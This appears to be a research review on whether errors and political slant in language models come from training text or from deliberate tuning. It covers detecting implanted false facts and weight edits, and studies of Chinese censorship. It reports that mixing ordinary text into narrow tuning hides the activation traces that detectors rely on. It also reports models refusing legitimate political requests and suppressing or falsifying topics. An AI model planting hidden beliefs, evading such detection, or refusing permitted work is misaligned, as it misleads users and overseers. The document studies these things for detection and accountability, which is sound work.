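Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the training examples are known and half are unknown, the model should score about 40.6% when it has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and about 36.4% once it has learned the unknown ones too.

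Stopping training early avoids most of the damage. When every training example was a fact the model didn't know, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had known best if training stopped at the best point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5-1.5B learned 8,000 new facts alongside 8,000 known ones, and its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points. Its accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

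They then taught the model which country various invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes. After a million new facts, the realistic names had lowered the model's accuracy on real places by up to 39 points. The codes had lowered it by at most 4, although the model had learned those facts just as well. A general habit of guessing or a shortage of storage should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both cases.

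Kaplan and colleagues conclude that learning new facts interferes with old ones that the model represents similarly. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score for "Greece" when the question is about Milan, in proportion to how similarly the model represents the two names. If Greece appeared in the new facts more often than other countries, this interference could bias the model's errors towards Greece, even if the data contained no false statements about Milan.

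*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes another unintended effect that pushes errors in a particular direction. After learning a new fact, models sometimes used its key word in unrelated contexts. The word's probability before training predicted the strength of this effect. The effect occurred in both continued pretraining and instruction tuning, so its presence doesn't show at which stage an error arose.

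The damage may be smaller in ordinary post-training, which contains fewer isolated facts. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 general instruction examples, its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting point. When they also trained the model to stay close to its earlier output probabilities, accuracy ended 1.7 points below the peak. In the experiment with 8,000 new facts, the same method reduced the drop from about 15 points to about 2.

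Another remedy is to remove facts the base model doesn't know from the training examples. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote 3,468 instruction examples to contain only claims the base model could recall consistently. After Qwen 3 4B trained on the rewritten examples, evidence supported 56% of the claims in its short biographies, compared with 36% after training on the originals. But the model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell by half. Some of the errors after training on the originals therefore came from teaching the model to write answers that went beyond its knowledge.

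Accidents like these can produce an error that the base model doesn't make, so an investigator who suspects deliberate tuning needs evidence that somebody trained or edited the model on the topic of the error.

### Reading the topic of tuning from activations

Model diffing means comparing a model's weights or activations before and after a training stage. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens, a model diffing method that doesn't require knowing what to look for.

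In one study, researchers ran both versions of a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the suspected tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the earlier version's activations from the later version's and averaged the result over the samples. They translated this average difference into words, and also added it to the tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions, which pushed its answers towards the topic of the tuning. For a model trained on false baking advice, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", and adding it made the model respond to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cake.

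One study tested 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. An AI agent received the activation results for each model, asked the original and fine-tuned versions up to five questions, and wrote down what it thought the fine-tuning had been for. It identified at least the broad aim for 91% of the models. The best agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

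Identifying the topic is much easier than identifying the specific claim. For a model with implanted facts, an agent that wrote only "baking" would have counted as a success. Only 30% of the descriptions earned one of the top two grades, which required more detail. Signs of baking also don't show why a model was trained on the topic, since a company might train a model on recipes for a cooking app.

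The method still worked when Minder and colleagues compared the tuned chat model with the original base model, a difference that also included all of the ordinary post-training. The ordinary post-training left little or no readable trace. The researchers think the traces from narrow tuning come from overfitting. When every training document is about the same topic, the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time, even when processing unrelated text.

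This explanation suggests that mixing in ordinary text is an easy way to hide the tuning. Mixing 40,000 documents about a false claim with the same amount of ordinary web text left the agents unable to reliably identify even the topic. Even a tenth as much ordinary text weakened the trace considerably. In one small Llama model, mixing also weakened the false belief, but the other two models kept most of it. Mixing can also hide the tuning unintentionally, because the recipe Slocum and colleagues used to implant claims already includes an equal number of ordinary web pages.

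### Detecting edits to single facts

Someone who wants to change one fact can also edit the weights directly. Methods such as ROME alter a single weight matrix so that, for example, the model completes "The chancellor of Germany is" with a different name. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues tried to recover the new name from the edited matrix without knowing what question the edit concerned.

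To train their method, EditScope, the researchers made hundreds of separate edits to a model and saved each edited matrix with the answer it was meant to produce. They then inserted these matrices one at a time, gave the model the same meaningless input every time, and trained some of its other weights until it output the intended answer for each matrix. For new edits made with ROME or a close variant, EditScope recovered the intended answer 88.5% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the model. It was nearly as accurate for kinds of fact that the training examples didn't include.

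EditScope recovers only the answer. An investigator who finds "France" still has to work out whose birthplace, or what other fact, somebody changed.

Youssef and colleagues also undid many of the edits. A standard calculation splits any matrix into a sum of simple components and ranks them by size. An edit tends to dominate the largest components, so removing them can restore the original answer. Removing the best number of components restored it for 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, 80% in Llama 3 and 63% in Qwen2.5.

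An investigator who already suspects particular facts can use a simpler test. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained a classifier to separate edited facts from unedited ones, using either the model's activations or its output probabilities. Edits made with ROME stood out because the model became unusually confident in the new answer. Methods that train a second network to calculate the changes left subtler signs. The study used two older base models. High confidence may be less informative in a chatbot, because post-training also raises confidence in ordinary errors.

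### Why a missing trace does not clear a model

These methods need very different kinds of access:

| Method | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Asking both versions the same question | The ability to query the base model and the post-trained model |
| Cross-tuning | The weights of two base models, and the post-training data of both |
| Activation Difference Lens | The weights from before and after the suspected tuning |
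| EditScope | The edited weights, and many known edits to the same model |
| Classifier for edited facts | A list of suspect facts, known edits to a similar model, and activations or output probabilities |

Outside researchers can meet these requirements for some open models. For most commercial chatbots, they can't even query the base model.

An investigator with full access to a model could still fail to detect that someone had fine-tuned it. The detectors for edited facts are designed to find direct changes to the weights, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* explicitly excludes changes made by fine-tuning. They could therefore miss a change that a developer made by training the model on a few thousand question-and-answer pairs.

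Comparing versions also fails to detect tampering with the pretraining text, because both versions then contain the false claim and it does not appear as a difference between them.

Finding no trace of tuning is less reassuring when the method often misses real tuning. Suppose an investigator initially sees a 20% chance that somebody tuned the model on a topic, and the method never raises a false alarm. If it detects 91% of such tuning, finding no trace lowers the chance to about 2%. If mixing in ordinary text has cut the detection rate to 10%, finding no trace lowers the chance only to about 18%.

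## What explains slanted answers about China: training text or deliberate tuning?

Chatbots from both American and Chinese companies can give answers about China that favor its government, but probably for different reasons. Chinese state media content appears widely in the web text that developers everywhere collect. Chinese law also requires the country's developers to restrict political content. Researchers have documented both causes, which makes China a good real-world case for telling them apart.

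### State media in the training text

In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 newspaper articles traced to such scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both sets state-coordinated media. The articles were written to persuade people, not models, so any slant a model picks up from them counts as statistical rather than as deliberate tuning.

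The first of their six studies searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for Chinese documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Among documents about soccer or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

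Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, and most shared only some passages with the originals. Official phrasing had evidently spread to other kinds of websites, so a developer who excluded government and news sites would still collect most of these documents.

Waight and colleagues also looked for traces of this material in the output of commercial models. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave the first ten words to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and compared each completion with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if fewer than 40% of the characters needed changing to match that ending. By this measure, the models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The models were therefore probably trained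 on such material, but this doesn't show that the material affected their answers to questions.

*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the researchers' companion site, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. It covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among others. The comparison with older models is loose because the researchers told the new ones to continue the text without comment. The new models could also write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, which gave the scoring program more text to search for a match.

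### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether such text can change a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained three versions, each on up to 64,000 examples:

- news that the government had scripted;
- other news from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length;
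- general Chinese web text of similar length, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

The second and third versions are matched controls for the first. All three and the original model then received the same post-training on mostly English instructions. The researchers asked each model 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged which of two answers was more favorable.

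After 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but less so. Part of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and part from the scripts. Here is how the models answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 examples:

| Added training text | Answer, in summary |
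|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, a democratic country |

Nobody had trained these models on questions and answers about China, so the experiment is good evidence that news text alone can produce a slant. The result also held for Llama 3.1 8B.

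The size of the effect in a commercial model is harder to know. Llama was trained on the scripted news at the end of its pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence, whereas a commercial model may be trained on it mixed with everything else. The effect also shrank when the researchers translated the post-training instructions into Chinese. Commercial developers may well use Chinese examples in post-training, so their models could show a smaller effect. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favorable, not how much more favorable it was, and the published error bars cover variation between questions but not between training runs.

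### The same question in two languages

A model draws more heavily on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese. If state media have influenced commercial models, those models should therefore describe China more favorably in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favorable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time for other questions. With a language model as the judge and a similar set of questions, the figures for China were:

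| Model | Chinese prompt gave the more favorable answer |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |

The same pattern appeared when the researchers used questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of state media. Ordinary Chinese writers may also describe their country more warmly than English-language writers do, and general Chinese text also had some effect in the Llama experiment. Post-training could contribute by accident, for example if a developer's examples of balanced political answers were mostly in English. A gap between two answers also doesn't show which one is slanted, because the English answer could be too harsh.

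The last of the six studies extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers. The models described countries with little press freedom more favorably in the local language than in English. For countries with a free press, the gap was close to zero or slightly reversed. Questions about the United States mostly didn't show the pattern, so the models weren't just more favorable in those languages generally. The result also held when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language, and for three of the four models when Chinese did.

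However, this result is only a correlation. Countries with less press freedom also tend to differ from other countries in wealth, how much text they put online and how safe it is for ordinary people to criticise the government. Differences were also much smaller for questions about political leaders, especially in the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

*Cross-National Audit*, another page on the companion site, repeats the analysis with newer models and finds the same relationship. Unlike the original study, it leaves out questions that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. For DeepSeek, the analysis therefore omits a third of the questions, probably the ones that a developer's restrictions affected most.

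Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive and that each result has other possible explanations, but they argue that state media best explain all six results together. They also believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional.

### Which of these results concern facts?

The studies of tone are stronger evidence of a systematic slant than of systematic factual error, because a favorable answer isn't necessarily false. Many of the questions asked for opinions, such as whether Xi Jinping is a good leader. Whether China is a democracy depends partly on the definition, although most political scientists would reject the answer the model gave after training on scripted news.

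Some answers contain claims that a reader can check. When Waight and colleagues asked whether Chinese local elections were fair, the Llama model trained on general web text answered that China has a multi-party electoral system. China has eight small legal parties besides the Communist Party, but they accept its leadership and don't compete with it for power. The misleading answer came from a control model rather than the one trained on scripted news, so it isn't evidence that scripted news has an effect.

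The best evidence on checkable facts comes from a supplementary study of childhood vaccination. Waight and colleagues collected the official ages for 1,128 vaccine doses in 59 countries, then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be for each dose.

Every model gave the American age most often. For doses where a country's official age differed from the American one, the models gave the American age 50.8% (Opus) to 68.8% (GPT-4) of the time. Among these doses, the country's own age was a more common answer when a larger share of its language's speakers lived there. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o gave the local age 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived in the country, and 16.8% if 98% did.

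These answers lean predictably toward American ages, and it's hard to see why anyone would have tuned a model to give those to Turkish or Japanese parents. The likelier cause is that American schedules are much more common in the training text, so models default to them. But the questions didn't name a country, so an American age wasn't strictly wrong, even though parents writing in those languages would most likely need the local one.

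### What Chinese law requires of developers

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). Many services must pass a security assessment before release. In 2025, the internet regulator reported that companies such as 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

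These documents are direct evidence of intent, but they don't show that every slanted answer from a Chinese model is deliberate. The rules cover training data as well as outputs. Developers must ensure that the data is lawful, and the regulator reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable sources. A developer can therefore also comply by choosing the pretraining text, which would make the resulting slant deliberate too.

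### Refusals and wrong answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

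The gap in completely inaccurate answers was smaller. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, but BaiChuan's was about 8%, within the 6–10% range of OpenAI's models. BaiChuan's low rate may be misleading because it answered so few questions. If the percentages include refusals in the total, about 21% of BaiChuan's actual answers and about 34% of DeepSeek's were completely inaccurate. The automatic scoring agreed with human judgments only 83% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

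Wrong answers took several forms, and they don't all suggest the same cause. One Chinese model's answer to a question about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng was that no official information in China identified him as an activist, and that everyone should obey the law. This looks like the result of a rule about what to say. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A censor would have little reason to invent that. The model may have guessed because censorship had left very little about him in its training text.

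### Can missing text explain the refusals?

Pan and Xu made three comparisons to see whether something other than the developers' restrictions could explain the gap between Chinese and other models.

One comparison was between each model's refusals in Chinese and in English. If Chinese training text were the main cause, each model should refuse far more often in Chinese. All the models did refuse somewhat more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese models and the others. The test isn't conclusive, because a Chinese company may also choose different English training text from an American one.

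Another comparison used the 30 least sensitive questions, on topics for which the censored search engine Baidu still returns information. The Chinese models refused these much less often, so weak technology or general caution is unlikely to explain their refusals. Gaps in the training text still could, because censors remove text on the same topics that the law restricts. Pan and Xu also counted short answers containing phrases such as "I don't know" as refusals, so in some cases the model may have lacked the information.

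The third comparison was over time. Of the four Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least, and it was the only one that dated from before the rules took effect. One model can't establish a trend, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain the difference. They describe their study as observational and do not claim that regulation caused the refusals.

### Changing only the country

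Comparing models by country of origin makes it hard to separate the effect of regulation from the effects of training data and design. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by giving each model the same request and changing only the place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country.

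They also varied whether a request was for an opinion or for help organising people. Chinese models refused more often when the request could help people act together, even if the proposed action was peaceful and supported the government. This is difficult to explain by state media in the training text, because training on praise for the government should make a model more willing to help its supporters. The pattern fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors focus more on posts that could bring people together than on criticism.

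Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment still doesn't identify how a restriction got into a model. They found the effect of the country in open-weight models too, which suggests that at least part of the restriction is in the weights rather than in a filter on a company's servers. They also found that the overall gap in refusals between Chinese and American models depends on which models are compared. This calls for caution about Pan and Xu's averages, but it doesn't affect the results from changing one detail within a request.

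### Restrictions outside the model's reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 shows users the reasoning it writes before an answer, so researchers can compare the two. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored.

For four topics, DeepSeek's server returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, and for eight more it returned nothing. The error message is probably the clearest sign of a deliberate restriction in any of these studies, because it comes from the software around the model and not from next-token prediction.

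For another 72 topics, the reasoning contained words from the question but the final answer contained none of them. None of the 20 comparison topics, which did not concern China, produced either result. This suggests that something suppressed the topic between the reasoning and the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model knew the censored facts, since the model could have simply repeated words from the question in its reasoning.

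Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and compared V3's answers with R1's. R1's answers tended to leave out references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilization. Both models come from the same company, so V3 may share some of R1's restrictions, and this method could miss part of what R1 omits.

### Cases that fit both causes or neither

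Chinese models not only take a favorable tone but also repeat specific falsehoods. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which five Chinese models repeated or failed to correct ten false claims 60% of the time. NewsGuard took the claims from state-affiliated media, which may have been in the models' pretraining data. As in the experiments with consistently wrong mathematics, a model has little basis for rejecting a false claim that is consistent across its training text. Deliberately tuning a model to follow the official position would produce the same answers.

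*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a classifier that could tell sanitised Chinese text from other text with 91% accuracy, and found signs of censorship in every model it evaluated. This finding is similarly ambiguous, since an answer can resemble censored text because the model learned from such text or because its developer restricted the answer.

American models sometimes refuse to criticise foreign governments, and neither state media nor Chinese regulation explains this well. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports on a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. Its researchers sent requests from Australia asking ten models, most of them American, for political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14%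 of those about freer countries.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but complied with all five about Donald Trump. One refusal from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick included a statement that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests.

A plausible explanation is that the slant comes from pretraining and an unintended effect of post-training. The models learned about Chinese law in pretraining, and their developers then trained them not to help with illegal acts. As a result, they may apply Chinese law to someone in Australia. The differences between American models suggest that developers' choices matter, even when the developers didn't want the result.

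### How the evidence divides

| Observation | Better explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 gave more favorable answers after training on scripted news | Training text | The matched controls changed less, and no example taught it answers about China |
| American models are more favorable to China in Chinese than in English | Training text | Their developers have no obvious motive to favor China in one language only |
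| Models give American vaccination ages in other languages | Training text | The most common schedule wins, and no one gains from the error |
| DeepSeek's server returned a risk warning | Deliberate restriction | The warning is not text that the model predicted |
| Chinese models refuse to help organise even pro-government action in China | Deliberate restriction | State media would teach a model to support the government, not to refuse |
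| A Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist | Either | Censors may have removed the text from the web, or the developer may have removed it from the training data |
| Chinese models repeat false claims from state media | Either | Pretraining and tuning could both teach the official position |
| American models refuse to criticise Xi Jinping | Neither alone | Knowledge of Chinese law may combine with general safety training |

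Both causes can affect the same model. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favorable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions, in English as well as Chinese. A slant this strong in both languages suggests that Chinese state media in the training text isn't the only cause, since its effect on Llama was weaker in English. But DeepSeek may have trained on much more Chinese text than OpenAI did, and may have selected it differently. DeepSeek has published the weights of R1's base model, so researchers could compare it with R1 to see how much of the slant was there before post-training.
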